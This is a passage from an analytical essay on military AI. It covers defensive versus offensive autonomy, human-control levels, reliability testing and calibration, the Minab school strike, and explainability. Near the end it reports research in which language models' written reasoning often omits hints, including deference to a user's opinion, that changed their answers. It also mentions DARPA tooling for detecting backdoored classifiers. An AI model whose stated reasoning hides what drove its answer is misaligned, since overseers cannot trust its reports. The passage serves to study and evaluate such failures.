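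The Lieber Institute article describes defensive cyber operations as reactive and offensive ones as taken on the actor's own initiative, but the two share many of the same tools. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) gives the example of automated penetration testing, which finds weaknesses in a network that a defender can repair or an attacker can exploit. Blocking hostile traffic on one's own network is close to intercepting incoming fire. Breaking into the server that sends the traffic resembles counter-battery fire, but the server may belong to a hospital whose computers the attacker has taken over.

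Maven already handles both threat warning and target nomination. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that advanced AI systems are generally not inherently offensive or defensive, and that their context makes them one or the other. On a shared platform, that context can change after the model has produced its output. A radar warning that is right only 5 percent of the time may be good enough to put a gun crew on alert. If the software then traces the supposed drone to a launch site and adds the site to a target list, a planner may see the location without seeing how unreliable the original warning was. The platform therefore needs separate standards for each function and a record of how reliable each piece of information was when it entered.

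### Rival dividing lines

Several authors have proposed lines that don't depend on the word "defensive". The table applies four of them, and interception itself, to the hard cases. It treats the shared platform's functions separately because no single answer fits them all.

| Case | Stops an attack under way? | Aimed at objects? | Reacts instead of searching? | Bounded area? | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
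| Ship's gun against a missile | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually | No |
| Ship's gun against people ashore | Sometimes | No | Sometimes | Rarely | No |
| Launcher before it fires | No | Yes, with a crew | No | Rarely | No |
| Counter-battery fire | Partly | Yes, with a crew | Yes | Rarely | No |
| Fleeing commander | No | No | No | Rarely | No |
| Blocking traffic on one's own network | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually |
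| Breaking into an attacker's server | Sometimes | Yes | Sometimes | No | Sometimes |
| Platform: warning of aircraft | Helps to | Yes | Yes | Usually | Yes |
| Platform: nominating targets | Rarely | Not always | No | Rarely | Until someone attacks |

Canning's slogan for the line between objects and people was "let the machines target other machines". In Canning's view, the weapon should target the bow or the arrow and leave the archer to human operators. This line rules out the beach and the commander, and it explains why anti-personnel mines provoke far more opposition than anti-tank mines. Lundgren and Wood add the technical reason that machines are generally better at identifying platforms than at judging whether a person is a combatant.

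The rule of targeting weapons rather than people works badly for launchers and guns, because both have crews. Canning acknowledged that people might still die as a secondary consequence. His list of precedents includes both Patriot and a Tomahawk missile that flew a winding search pattern to find enemy ships, and an attack on such a ship would endanger its crew. People near the target can also be at risk. A guest on ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* describes missiles that home in on radars without supervision after launch, and points out that the radar might be on top of a school or a hospital.

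Distinguishing weapons that react from weapons that search separates guns such as Phalanx from loitering munitions such as Israel's Harpy, which can circle for hours looking for radar signals. The longer a weapon searches, the more the situation can change after a person has released it. But Harpy also reacts in a sense, since a radar signal triggers its attack. To exclude it, the rule would have to require that a weapon react to something that will cause harm within moments, which is nearly the definition of interception. Even then, counter-battery fire remains a borderline case.

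The area a weapon covers matters because it limits who can be nearby. A gun with a reach of 1.5 kilometres covers about 7 square kilometres, while a weapon searching a box 50 kilometres on each side covers 2,500, or roughly 350 times as much. Defense One (2025) observes that a ship firing automatically in open water could cause a disaster for bystanders but is unlikely to, and that greater autonomy is now reaching drone defences on land. The American Mind's *Machines Under Command* would base the rule on the surroundings, so a system in central Tehran would need a person to authorise each engagement. A line based on where a weapon operates is the best one for distinguishing two uses of the same weapon, but it is nearly useless in cyberspace, where malware can spread far beyond the network its users had in mind. It would also seem to favour an automatic strike on a supposed commander alone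 in a desert, even if the software had identified the wrong man.

Reversibility is a better criterion than the others for sorting the cyber and platform cases. Operators can usually restore a blocked connection or delete a label. But they can't recall an interceptor, so a strict ban on automating irreversible acts would forbid automated missile defence, the use with the strongest case for automation. Holding fire can also cause irreversible harm if the missile then hits the ship.

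A combination of conditions works better than any single dividing line. Automatic fire is most defensible against an object already on its way to hit something, in an area that the defenders know to be clear. CEPA, a think tank that studies European security, reaches a similar conclusion without relying on the idea of defence. It expects autonomous engagement to remain limited to cases with reliable training data, easily recognised military targets and a low risk to bystanders. ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* likewise recommends limits on targets, duration, area and the presence of civilians. According to ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), armed forces have generally used such weapons against missiles, radars and warships where civilians are absent, but are loosening those limits. A good record under the old limits is therefore weak evidence of what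 will happen under looser ones.

### The case for a special allowance, and its critics

Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) argue that one standard of human control for every weapon would be either too strict or too lax, and that milder control may be enough for certain defensive systems. The graded scheme they developed has five levels:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. Software suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
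3. Software selects a target and a person must approve the attack.
4. Software selects and attacks, while a supervisor can abort.
5. Software selects and attacks with no further human involvement.

Levels 1 and 2 are the default. States could agree on exceptions according to what the weapon does, where it operates and how it works. Level 4 might be acceptable only for weapons whose sole function is defence against objects. Missile interception in a controlled setting would qualify, but a gun that also fires at people ashore would not. Strikes on crewed launchers or artillery could reach level 3 only if people had already chosen the targets during planning, or in places such as deserts or the high seas with no civilians present. The fleeing commander would normally stay at level 1 or 2. The scheme sorts most of the hard cases sensibly because it uses several criteria.

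Other supporters rely more heavily on the label. Watts's *Written Evidence (AIW0014)* quotes the US delegation to UN talks referring to "defensive autonomous weapon systems". Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force, but would exempt "time-critical defensive systems". An army could claim that counter-battery fire belongs in that category. The minimum is also very low for the systems that are not exempt. An Israeli officer reported spending 20 seconds on each name from Lavender, which is four times the proposed minimum.

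Bode and Watts reject the assumption that air defence is unproblematic. They quote the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that seeks a treaty on autonomous weapons, which accepted Iron Dome and Phalanx because they operate within tight limits in fairly controlled environments, they target munitions, and a person can override them. Bode and Watts reply that decades of automation have left operators with "minimal but impossibly complex roles". Operators must supervise a process they can barely follow and spot its rare mistakes within seconds. As more states accept this arrangement, they argue, it becomes the normal standard of human control for other weapons too.

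Their evidence shows that supervision is weak more convincingly than it shows that interception should be less automated. They studied systems involved in well-known disasters, and those cases can't show how often the systems worked or whether crews would have done better by hand. But their criticism of the override is hard to answer. If a veto would come too late, a weapon nominally at level 4 is really at level 5. Amoroso and Tamburrini consider level 5 incompatible with meaningful human control unless tight limits on space and time keep the weapon's targeting decisions traceable to a person. The case for Phalanx then has to rest mostly on its limits and its targets rather than on the veto.

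Machine learning makes the scheme harder to apply. Amoroso and Tamburrini treat learned decision-making as a reason for more human control, because it makes a weapon less predictable. But in close defence, learned models are most useful against small drones, which can leave too little time for anyone to approve a shot. The lack of time then supports making the exception for such a weapon, while its unpredictability counts against it. An army could keep level 4 by limiting where and when the system may fire, but it would still need evidence of how often the model mistakes something harmless for a drone.

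## Reliability: what must be shown before a system is used

Reliability is how consistently a system performs to a stated standard under stated conditions. For a drone detector, evidence of reliability includes how often it mistakes birds for drones. A claim about its reliability might be "In daylight and dry weather, the detector finds at least 95 percent of small drones within two kilometres and raises at most one false alarm a day." A tester can check this claim, and an officer can see that it doesn't cover night or rain. "The detector is 95 percent accurate" is not yet a claim about reliability because it leaves out the conditions.

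People often use accuracy, robustness, predictability and safety as if they meant the same thing as reliability. Accuracy on a test set is the share of its examples that a model gets right, and it carries over to the field only if conditions there resemble the test set. Robustness is how well performance holds up outside the stated conditions, such as in fog. Predictability is how well people can foresee what a system will do. A detector that misses every drone with rotors is unreliable, but a crew that knows about the gap can predict the misses and post a lookout. Safety concerns harm rather than performance. A gun that reliably hits incoming missiles is still unsafe if a friendly ship lies behind them. An unreliable video labeller may do no harm if analysts check every label.

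A single accuracy figure averages over conditions. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, against 84 percent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30 percent. Today's models are probably much better, but a single figure still hides differences between conditions. If a model scored 60 percent on a test where a quarter of the images showed bad weather, and it got 30 percent of those right, it must have got 70 percent of the rest right. A unit that had bad weather half the time would then get only 50 percent accuracy from it.

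Showing that errors are rare takes many trials. If a system makes no errors in n independent trials, a tester can be 95 percent confident only that its true error rate is below roughly 3/n. So 300 flawless trials support a claim of fewer than one error in 100. Patriot batteries shot down about one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 coalition sorties in 2003. Showing that a successor does better would take some 60,000 sorties without a mistake, which is more than any army will fly for a test. Simulation can provide that many trials, but testers then also have to show that it matches real radar, weather and aircraft.

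### Calibration

Many systems attach a confidence to each output, and people need to know whether they can take it literally. Calibration is the match between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, give the formal condition. Let θ be the probability that the system states for a case, and let ω equal 1 if the case really is positive. The system is calibrated if

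Pr(ω = 1 | θ) = θ

Among all the vehicles to which a calibrated model gives a 70 percent chance of being a launcher, 70 percent are launchers. Testers check this by grouping outputs by stated confidence and counting how many were right. Here are invented results for 1,000 vehicle labels:

| Stated confidence | Labels | Correct | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 110 | 55% |
| 80% | 300 | 210 | 70% |
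| 95% | 500 | 425 | 85% |

This model is overconfident at every level. An officer who takes the 95 percent literally expects 25 of the 500 labels to be wrong, but 75 are. A gap that large can reverse a decision. If the deaths on the *Stark* are weighed against those on Iran Air Flight 655, a crew in the Persian Gulf in 1988 needed to be about 89 percent sure before firing. A crew relying on this model's 95 percent would have concluded that it was sure enough to fire, even though such labels are right only 85 percent of the time.

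Engineers can often correct the display easily, in this case by showing 85 wherever the model outputs 95. The correction holds only while conditions stay the same. A well-calibrated model can also be uninformative. A model that gave every resident of Gaza a 2 percent chance of being a fighter would be almost perfectly calibrated, but it wouldn't help anyone distinguish fighters from civilians.

### Declining to answer

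A system can withhold an answer when its confidence is low and pass the case to a person. This is called abstention, and the share of cases the system still answers is called its coverage. The model in the table makes 255 errors if it answers everything. Answering only when its stated confidence is 95 percent reduces that to 75 errors, but coverage falls to half and people have to label the other 500 vehicles. That would take one person ten hours at 72 seconds per vehicle, the pace implied by the Army's ambition of a thousand target decisions an hour. The 500 also include the hardest cases, since those are the ones with low confidence.

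Agarwal and colleagues tested this division of labour in an online fact-checking experiment with GPT-4o. Accuracy was highest when the software decided the cases in which its confidence was high and people decided the rest. The researchers then estimated the results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model from 2026. The best arrangement would still give people a substantial share of the cases, though far fewer than with GPT-4o, and would be barely more accurate than letting the software decide everything.

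This result is a reason not to assume that human review always improves accuracy, but it applies only weakly to targeting. The statements came from a database with known answers, nobody was trying to fool the software, and the method assumes that the AI's assessments are calibrated. The experiment also treated wrongly accepting a statement and wrongly rejecting one as equally serious errors.

If a missile defence system abstains when time is short, the effect is the same as a decision to hold fire. Low confidence is also an unreliable sign that an object is unfamiliar. A classifier that has only the labels "tank" and "truck" must divide its confidence between them, so it may label a combine harvester a tank with 97 percent confidence. Developers need a separate check on whether an image resembles anything in the training data.

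### Changed conditions and deliberate deception

Distribution shift, the gap between training data and actual use, can involve a change in how common things are as well as in how they look, as with snow or desert. Suppose an army trains a vehicle model on a front where half the vehicles are military, then uses it in a city where 5 percent are. Even if each kind of vehicle looks the same as before, the share of "military" labels that are correct falls from 90 percent to about 32 percent because military vehicles are rarer.

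The correct label for an image can also change. If rocket teams drive a certain pickup truck in spring and farmers have bought the same trucks by autumn, the photographs will look the same but the old label will be wrong. Someone has to find out who drives the trucks now, because more photographs of them won't correct the label.

Deception is harder to test for than weather, because an opponent looks for the conditions in which a model does worst and then makes them common. Suppose a model finds 95 percent of launchers in the open and 20 percent of those under netting. If one launcher in ten in the test set is under netting, the model finds 87.5 percent overall. An enemy who covers every launcher cuts that to 20 percent without tampering with the model. An Air Force Times report on drones in Ukraine quotes a source named Matviyuk as saying that automatic targeting captures less than half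 of the targets, "because they are all still camouflaged". An enemy can also exploit the opposite error by building plywood decoys, which draw fire when the model mistakes them for real targets.

A more useful test therefore measures how well the system performs after a skilled team has spent weeks trying to fool it with materials the enemy could afford. Even that result goes out of date because the enemy keeps learning.

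### Choosing the test after seeing the results

A developer can also raise a model's reported accuracy without improving the model. Janssens and Middeldorp call this probability hacking, after the practice of trying statistical analyses until one gives a publishable result. In their invented procurement case, the army demands 85 percent accuracy. Suppose the model's true accuracy is 80 percent. On a single test of 100 cases, it will get 85 or more right by luck about 13 percent of the time. If the developer runs 20 such tests on separate sets of images, the chance that at least one reaches 85 percent is about 94 percent, and the developer can report the best result without falsifying anything.

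Janssens and Middeldorp propose pre-registration, which the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt suggested for machine learning in 2018. The seller would register a system's research design in advance, explain the choice of data and any errors the data may contain, and record later updates. In the invented case, the army asks for the design only after buying the system, and the maker refuses, citing trade secrecy. Janssens and Middeldorp argue that governments have a duty to demand pre-registration. Without it, a commander, who can't review a model's outputs in real time, might take the blame in court for a flaw that someone introduced years earlier.

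They also write that a commander must be able to trust the outputs "blindly", but registration can't justify that much trust. Registering a test on fixed-wing drones doesn't show how the model performs on anything else, although a buyer who reads the file can see that gap. An independent tester using data the developer has never seen would catch selective reporting and manipulation more directly. Registration and independent testing work well together, and the file could stay classified so that an enemy can't learn from it where the model is weakest.

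### The strike on the school in Minab

These tests all apply to a model, but a targeting process also includes databases, deadlines and people. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile strike destroyed much of the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, during morning lessons. The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary US military inquiry had found the United States responsible. Accounts differ on whether one, two or three missiles hit the school, and *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (95.5 WSB, 2026), an Associated Press reconstruction, lists the number as still unknown.

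The school building was once part of the neighbouring Revolutionary Guards' navy base, which US forces were attacking that day. Satellite images show that between 2013 and 2016 a fence went up between the school and the base, the watchtowers near the school disappeared, and the school gained three public entrances and a painted sports field. A Washington Post analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that an outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth as early as 2017. The Defense Intelligence Agency's targeting data still labelled the building as military in 2026, and officers at Central Command used those data to create the coordinates for the strike.

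Several checks should have caught the error. Officers are expected to compare old entries with newer imagery. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that reviewers normally look at each target again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and can ask for computer vision to compare new and old images if something seems odd. It's unclear whether anyone did so. *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026) says three sources told CNN that the targeting platform carried repeated warnings to re-verify outdated intelligence, and that officials bypassed them for "expediency". One source said a separate surveillance tool had detected the changes at the site, but its findings never reached the database.

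On this account, the process failed even though no model misclassified anything. The entry was probably right when somebody wrote it. If each building on a target list has a 1 percent chance per year of changing from military to civilian use, then after ten years about 96 out of 1,000 entries are wrong. Strikes on those entries would hit civilian buildings even if a perfect image model confirmed that a building stood at every set of coordinates and every missile hit its aim point.

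The reported warnings worked much like abstention, since they marked entries that the platform couldn't verify and sent them back to people. Bypassing the warnings kept coverage high. A hard block would have removed every outdated entry from the opening day's list until an analyst had checked it, and analysts reportedly could not update everything in time, which would have been a real military disadvantage. But the building had been in the same place for years, so analysts could have checked it before the last day.

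### The disputed role of AI

In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Albergotti's sources blamed the people who compile target lists, and Albergotti argued that AI would probably have noticed the school, which appeared even in Iranian business listings. CNN's account gives this argument some support, because a surveillance tool apparently did detect the change. But adding another detector might not have helped, because nothing connected the detection to the database.

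Other evidence suggests that AI was involved. In *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Klare (2026) writes that senior officials credited Maven with identifying top-priority targets and helping to choose weapons in the campaign. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* raises the possibility that Maven or a similar tool reused the old label and made it falsely appear to be the result of analysis.

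By the autumn, descriptions of the Pentagon's findings had changed. In September, Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) listed reliance on AI-assisted targeting among the causes. In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the investigation blames flawed intelligence, out-of-date imagery and an overreliance on AI. These are second-hand accounts of an unpublished document, and they don't explain what the overreliance was. They would be consistent with the March accounts if people failed to update the entry and planners then assumed the software had checked it, but that is a guess that only the full report could confirm.

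### Casualties and the state of the inquiry

Iranian officials first gave a death toll of at least 175, and state media later reported that 168 children and 14 teachers had been killed. Counts that identify the victims are lower. Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* reports 157 named dead, including 123 children, and a possible total of up to 168. The Minab prosecutor's final count, reported by Crust News, is 156, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers. These two counts nearly agree, so a toll close to 160 seems most likely.

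Just Security's analysis finds the strike hard to reconcile with the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target, because the site was fixed and its civilian use was visible in commercial imagery. The analysis expresses doubt that the facts support a war crimes charge without evidence that commanders had been "specifically warned of the misclassification". CNN's report provides only part of that evidence, because an alert that an entry is old doesn't warn that the building is a school. In September, the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran went further, finding reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime and calling the failure to update the database more than negligence. The State Department said it did not consider the report credible.

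The Pentagon had not published its own findings by mid-October. Central Command had appointed an investigating officer from outside its chain of command, and senators tried in June to withhold Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's travel funds until the Pentagon delivered the results, according to ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026). President Trump said in June, "I don't think it was us." Crust News, again citing Bloomberg, reported that the investigation had been nearly finished for months and that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold it until after the 3 November elections at the earliest.

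### Who tests these systems in the United States

Companies test their own software first. The Pentagon office that buys a system then tests it during development. Each service also has an agency that runs operational tests, in which ordinary troops use the system under realistic conditions. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, an office Congress created in 1983, oversees this work for major programmes and reports to both Congress and the defense secretary. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office writes guidance on testing AI.

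In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the operational test office to cut its staff from 94 to 46 and stop using contractors, arguing that it duplicated work done elsewhere. The services still run their tests, but fewer people outside them check the results. Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy then set a goal of giving forces new commercial models within 30 days of public release. If a team ran 100 independent trials a day for those 30 days and found no errors, it could show only that the error rate was below about one in 1,000 under the conditions it had tested.

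To look for the kind of weakness behind the failure at Minab, testers could plant outdated entries in an exercise database and count how many reach the final strike list. More trials of the model alone would not have exposed that weakness. Participants would work to their usual deadlines and be able to bypass warnings as they normally can. Such a test needs people who know how schools, clinics and markets appear in military data, and the Pentagon has been losing them. In an October 2026 letter published by Rep. Crow's office (2026), House members wrote that Central Command's staff for preventing civilian harm had reportedly fallen from more than ten to one full-time employee. The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which supports all the regional commands, had gone from over 30 people to seven.

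## Interpretability: who needs an explanation, and whether one is required

Testing shows how often a system is right under stated conditions, but not why it produced a particular output. Suppose a well-calibrated image model labels a vehicle in a drone photograph as a rocket launcher with 85 percent confidence. About 85 in 100 such labels will be correct, but an officer who has to act on this one still can't tell whether it is.

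### Four terms and one launcher

Engineers and lawyers use four overlapping terms for what the officer is missing. Interpretability is how well a person can understand the way a model turns its inputs into outputs. If the model were a checklist of features such as long tubes, a heavy chassis and a tilting bed, anyone could read it and predict its label for a new vehicle. Nobody can do that with a neural network of millions of parameters. Explainability is the ability to state why a system produced a particular output, often by using a separate method that runs afterwards. The network stays unreadable, but a second program can highlight the part of the photograph that raised the score.

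Traceability is the ability to follow an output back through its records. For the launcher, these would show which drone took the photograph and when, which version of the model labelled it, and which analyst accepted the label. Transparency concerns who receives information about the system. *Through a Glass, Darkly* (Marijan, 2025) distinguishes internal transparency, which serves an army's own operators, from external transparency towards other states and the public. An army could brief its officers fully on the launcher model and publish nothing. Usage varies, and Marijan also describes transparency as a broad term that includes the others.

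A system can be explainable without being traceable. The most useful fact about the school at Minab was the age of its entry in the targeting database. Finding that fact depends on traceability, and even a perfect explanation of an image model's output would not have revealed it.

### What each user needs to know

Six kinds of people might ask about the launcher, and they have very different amounts of time.

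| Who | Time available | Question | What helps most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Weeks, before use | Which parts of the images drive the label? | Heat maps, feature scores, the training data |
| Tester | Weeks, before approval | Has the model learned a shortcut that will fail elsewhere? | Results for each condition, explanations that suggest new tests |
| Operator | Seconds or minutes | Is this the kind of case the model gets wrong? | The photograph, calibrated confidence, a short list of known weaknesses |
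| Commander | Minutes to days | What shows that this is a launcher, and who is near it? | Dated evidence from independent sources |
| Lawyer | Hours before a strike, longer for a weapons review | Does the evidence make this a lawful target? | The same evidence, with the doubts and gaps |
| Investigator | Months, afterwards | Which step failed, and who knew? | Complete records of data, versions, warnings and approvals |

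In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a presentation for the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, Gunning (2016) listed three things a user should know: why the system produced this output and not another, when it fails, and when to trust it. Only the first requires an explanation of the individual output. Operators can learn from training when the system fails, long before they use it in an operation.

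### How the main methods work and fail

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what caused the output and doesn't merely sound plausible. The surest way to get one is to use a model simple enough to read. For example, a checklist for identifying launchers might give three points for long tubes, two for a heavy chassis and one for a position near a known firing site, and flag any vehicle with five points or more. The calculation itself explains why a vehicle was flagged. A readable rule can still be bad, as the Patriot's missile criteria showed, but engineers can find and correct the fault.

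However, something has to find the tubes in the photograph's pixels before they can be counted for the checklist. That is normally a neural network, so only the last step is readable. The ICRC's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report by Arthur Holland Michel, treats each of a learned model's millions of parameters as an assumption that nobody wrote down.

Engineers can also keep the network and train a small, readable model to imitate it. Marijan notes that such surrogates only approximate the network. Suppose a network mislabels 50 of 1,000 vehicles, and the surrogate matches its output on 95 percent of the 1,000. The 50 vehicles on which they differ could be the same 50 that the network mislabeled, in which case the surrogate would explain none of the network's mistakes.

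**Heat maps** colour the parts of an image that mattered most to a label. One method works as follows:

1. Run the model on the photograph and record the launcher score, say 0.85.
2. Cover a small patch with grey and run the model again.
3. Record how far the score fell.
4. Repeat this for every patch, and colour the patches with the largest falls red.

If covering the tubes cuts the score to 0.30 and covering the road leaves it at 0.84, the map shows the tubes in red. If the road is red instead, the developer learns that the model relies on the surroundings, which is valuable to know before deployment. But the map shows only which parts of the image affected the score, not how the model interpreted them. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, recalls an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin in which a model produced very similar heat maps for "Siberian husky"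 and "transverse flute" from the same picture of a dog. Red tubes could likewise accompany the label "launcher" or "timber lorry", and an operator might take them as confirmation of either.

**Feature scores** divide a model's output among the facts it used. Suppose a model uses two facts about a vehicle, its tube-like load and its position near a firing site. It gives a 10 percent chance that the vehicle is a launcher when it has neither fact, 30 percent with the tubes alone, 20 percent with the position alone, and 80 percent with both. Adding the tubes first raises the estimate by 20 points, and adding them second raises it by 60. A common method averages the two and gives the tubes a score of 40 points. The same calculation gives the position 30, and the two scores add up to the full 70-point rise.

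The scores are calculated exactly, but an officer could easily misread them. They look like two separate pieces of evidence, although in this model neither fact affects the output much without the other. They also show what influenced the model, which may be a poor reason for a human decision. Seeing a poor reason can still be useful. The ICRC report mentions SKYNET, an American analytics system that used location and phone data to rate a well-known journalist as more likely to belong to Al Qaeda than many actual members. A list of the features behind that rating might have led an analyst to ask who else travels to meet militants and phones them often.

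Software can also link its output to the photographs, intercepts or reports that bear on it, so that the user can open them. The linked evidence may not be what produced the output, and the software may have left out a report that supports a different conclusion. But a user can judge a photograph of a launcher without knowing whether the model used it, so links can be valuable even when they don't show how the model reached its output. They therefore suit a commander who has time to read better than heat maps do.

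### A language model's stated reasoning

Large language models can write out their reasoning before they answer. Anyone can read it, but it may not be faithful, meaning that it may leave out something that influenced the answer. To test this, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a suggested answer in the prompt. If the model switches to the suggested answer, the suggestion influenced it, so faithful reasoning should mention the suggestion.

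Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 models whose parameters anyone can download, using 498 questions and six types of hint. When a hint influenced an answer, the worst model acknowledged it in its reasoning 39.7 percent of the time, and the best did so 89.9 percent of the time. Earlier work that Young cites found rates of 25 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1. In Young's tests, training method and model family mattered more than size, so an army can't assume a larger model gives more faithful reasons.

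One type of hint appeals to the model's tendency to agree with the user. In a headquarters, an analyst might write, "The colonel thinks this is a launcher. What do you think?" With such hints, the model's reasoning included an acknowledgment of the influence 53.9 percent of the time. In the other 46 percent, it contained no sign that the user's opinion had changed the answer, so the analyst in this example might read only an argument about tubes and chassis.

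A keyword count in the same study found acknowledgements in about 87.5 percent of the models' working notes but only 28.6 percent of their final answers. A system that hides the notes to save the officer's time would also hide most of these warnings.

These percentages depend on how the cases are classified. Young reports that three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The questions were also academic, and newer models may do better. Developers can train for faithfulness, but *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that gains on one measure may not carry over to others. Incomplete reasoning can still expose some errors, such as a wrong grid reference, but it is weak evidence that nothing else affected the answer.

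### DARPA's explainable AI programme

DARPA planned its explainable AI programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, by Gunning and Aha, describes the goal as systems whose models and decisions end users could understand and appropriately trust. Eleven teams worked on models and explanations, and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation.

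DARPA's Explainable AI programme began from the assumption that the most accurate models would be the hardest to explain. Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021), in *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*, found that explainability could sometimes improve accuracy instead. *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of slides by the programme's later manager, Turek, gives the example of a technique that checked whether an image classifier was using the same kind of evidence as in training. The technique raised accuracy on pictures of aircraft from 87.5 to 88.9 percent.

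About 12,700 people took part in the user studies, and they preferred systems that gave explanations. But Turek reports that explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for people to need help, and that the effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. Explanations helped more when the AI was wrong, especially in unusual cases. About 85 percent of the participants worked unsupervised, for instance on Amazon Mechanical Turk, so the results may not apply to officers in a command post.

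One of the more encouraging studies, *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), used the strategy game StarCraft II. Participants played a custom scenario alone, then with an AI helper, and then with the helper and explanations of its behaviour. They started with "impressively wrong" ideas of how the helper worked. Both their understanding of it and their joint performance improved with the explanations, and the study found no significant improvement without them.

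A medical study showed that people can understand a model and still get the answer wrong. Radiologists saw examples chosen to teach them how an algorithm diagnosed a collapsed lung, a common battlefield injury. They became better at predicting the algorithm's output than at judging whether the patient had the condition. Similarly, a military operator could predict that a model will label an object as a launcher without knowing whether it is one.

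The programme also produced a tool for finding "poisoned" classifiers, in which an attacker has tampered with the training so that a hidden trigger causes errors. People using the tool outperformed the automated detectors of 2020. This work suits testers, who can spend days on one model.

Users' trust rose further when they could correct a system as well as receive explanations. Preece and Cerutti (2019), in *Explainable AI for Intelligence Augmentation in Multi-Domain Operations*, call the ability to correct a system "tellability". For example, a local officer could tell the software that farmers have started driving the pickup trucks it associates with rocket teams. Higher trust is good only if the system is reliable, but the corrections could prevent mistakes.

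Research outside the programme is less favourable to explanations. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reviews studies in which explanations raised trust without making final decisions more accurate, or did no better than displaying the model's confidence. It also cites a survey that found inconsistent results across such studies. The case for giving explanations to developers and testers is therefore stronger than the case for giving them to users. The U.S. Department of Defense's *XAI* (2022), a project summary from after the programme ended, still called explainable AI "essential" if future troops were to understand and manage their machines.

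### The argument for a requirement

Even if explanations don't improve decisions on average, the law might require them. The argument runs as follows:

1. Whoever decides on an attack must judge whether the target is lawful and whether the expected civilian harm is acceptable.
2. Such a judgement needs reasons that concern this target.
3. An opaque output gives a conclusion without reasons.
4. A commander who attacks because of that output has therefore decided to trust a machine, and has not judged the target.

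The ICRC report argues that as a system combines more tasks, the user's only remaining choice is whether to rely on it. Holland Michel imagines a series of strikes that follow a system's recommendations and harm no civilians. If nobody in the chain of command sufficiently understood the system, and they trusted it only because of its record, that record alone couldn't prove that they had met their legal obligations, because people can act carelessly without causing harm.

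The ICRC, in its own observations on the report, asks for systems whose users can "understand and challenge their outputs". It also wants users to be able to check an output against another source, and considers relying on one output alone unlikely to satisfy the duty to assess the available information. This requires usable knowledge of a system's limits and assumptions, but it doesn't require commanders to follow a network's calculations.

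The third step is the weakest because a commander can get reasons from somewhere other than the model. If the launcher label leads an analyst to look at the photograph, and the analyst sees four tubes on a tilting bed, the photograph supplies the reason. The model only suggested where to look, as a soldier with a hunch might. The argument applies fully when the model's output is itself the evidence, as when a score is the main reason to believe that a man belongs to an armed group.

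Users most need to understand what a model leaves out, as a strike on a bomb factory in Hawijah, Iraq, in June 2015 illustrates. According to the ICRC report, planners used a collateral damage model that did not account for secondary explosions, and the strike killed 70 civilians. An official later said that anyone who knew the target was a car-bomb factory should have doubted the low estimate. The planners needed one sentence about this omission, and a detailed explanation of how the model had calculated the rest might have distracted them from it.

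People who know about a system's limitation may not act on it. The same report says that the air defence crews who shot down airliners over Ukraine in 2014 and Iran in 2020 probably knew that their systems received no air traffic control data. Besides being told about limitations, users therefore need time to check and a procedure that makes them do so.

### Wood's case for teaming over explanation

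Wood accepts that explanations help engineers design systems and find faults, but argues that they do much less for people who use those systems in combat. Many autonomous weapons contain no AI, and users of a close-in gun need to know when it works but don't need to know why. If an opaque weapon operates without supervision, nobody is there to read an explanation during the mission. If a person supervises it, a short explanation may omit the factor that matters, and a full one may take too long to read.

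Wood also thinks that explanations can make an army less careful. Commanders might assume that anyone with general training can operate any explainable system, and might cut the time people spend learning how a particular system behaves. Explainability could become a "check box" that gets a weapon approved even though its users can't interpret the explanations. For example, heat maps like those of the husky and the flute would satisfy a rule that merely required "an explanation".

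Wood thinks human-machine teaming matters more, in which a person trains with a particular system until they can predict its behaviour. Wood compares this to a handler working with a combat dog. The handler can't inspect the dog's mind and may know less than a psychologist about why dogs behave as they do, but can predict this dog better. Wood can tell apart six kinds of sniffing by a pet called Buddy, but doubts that a written description would help a stranger much.

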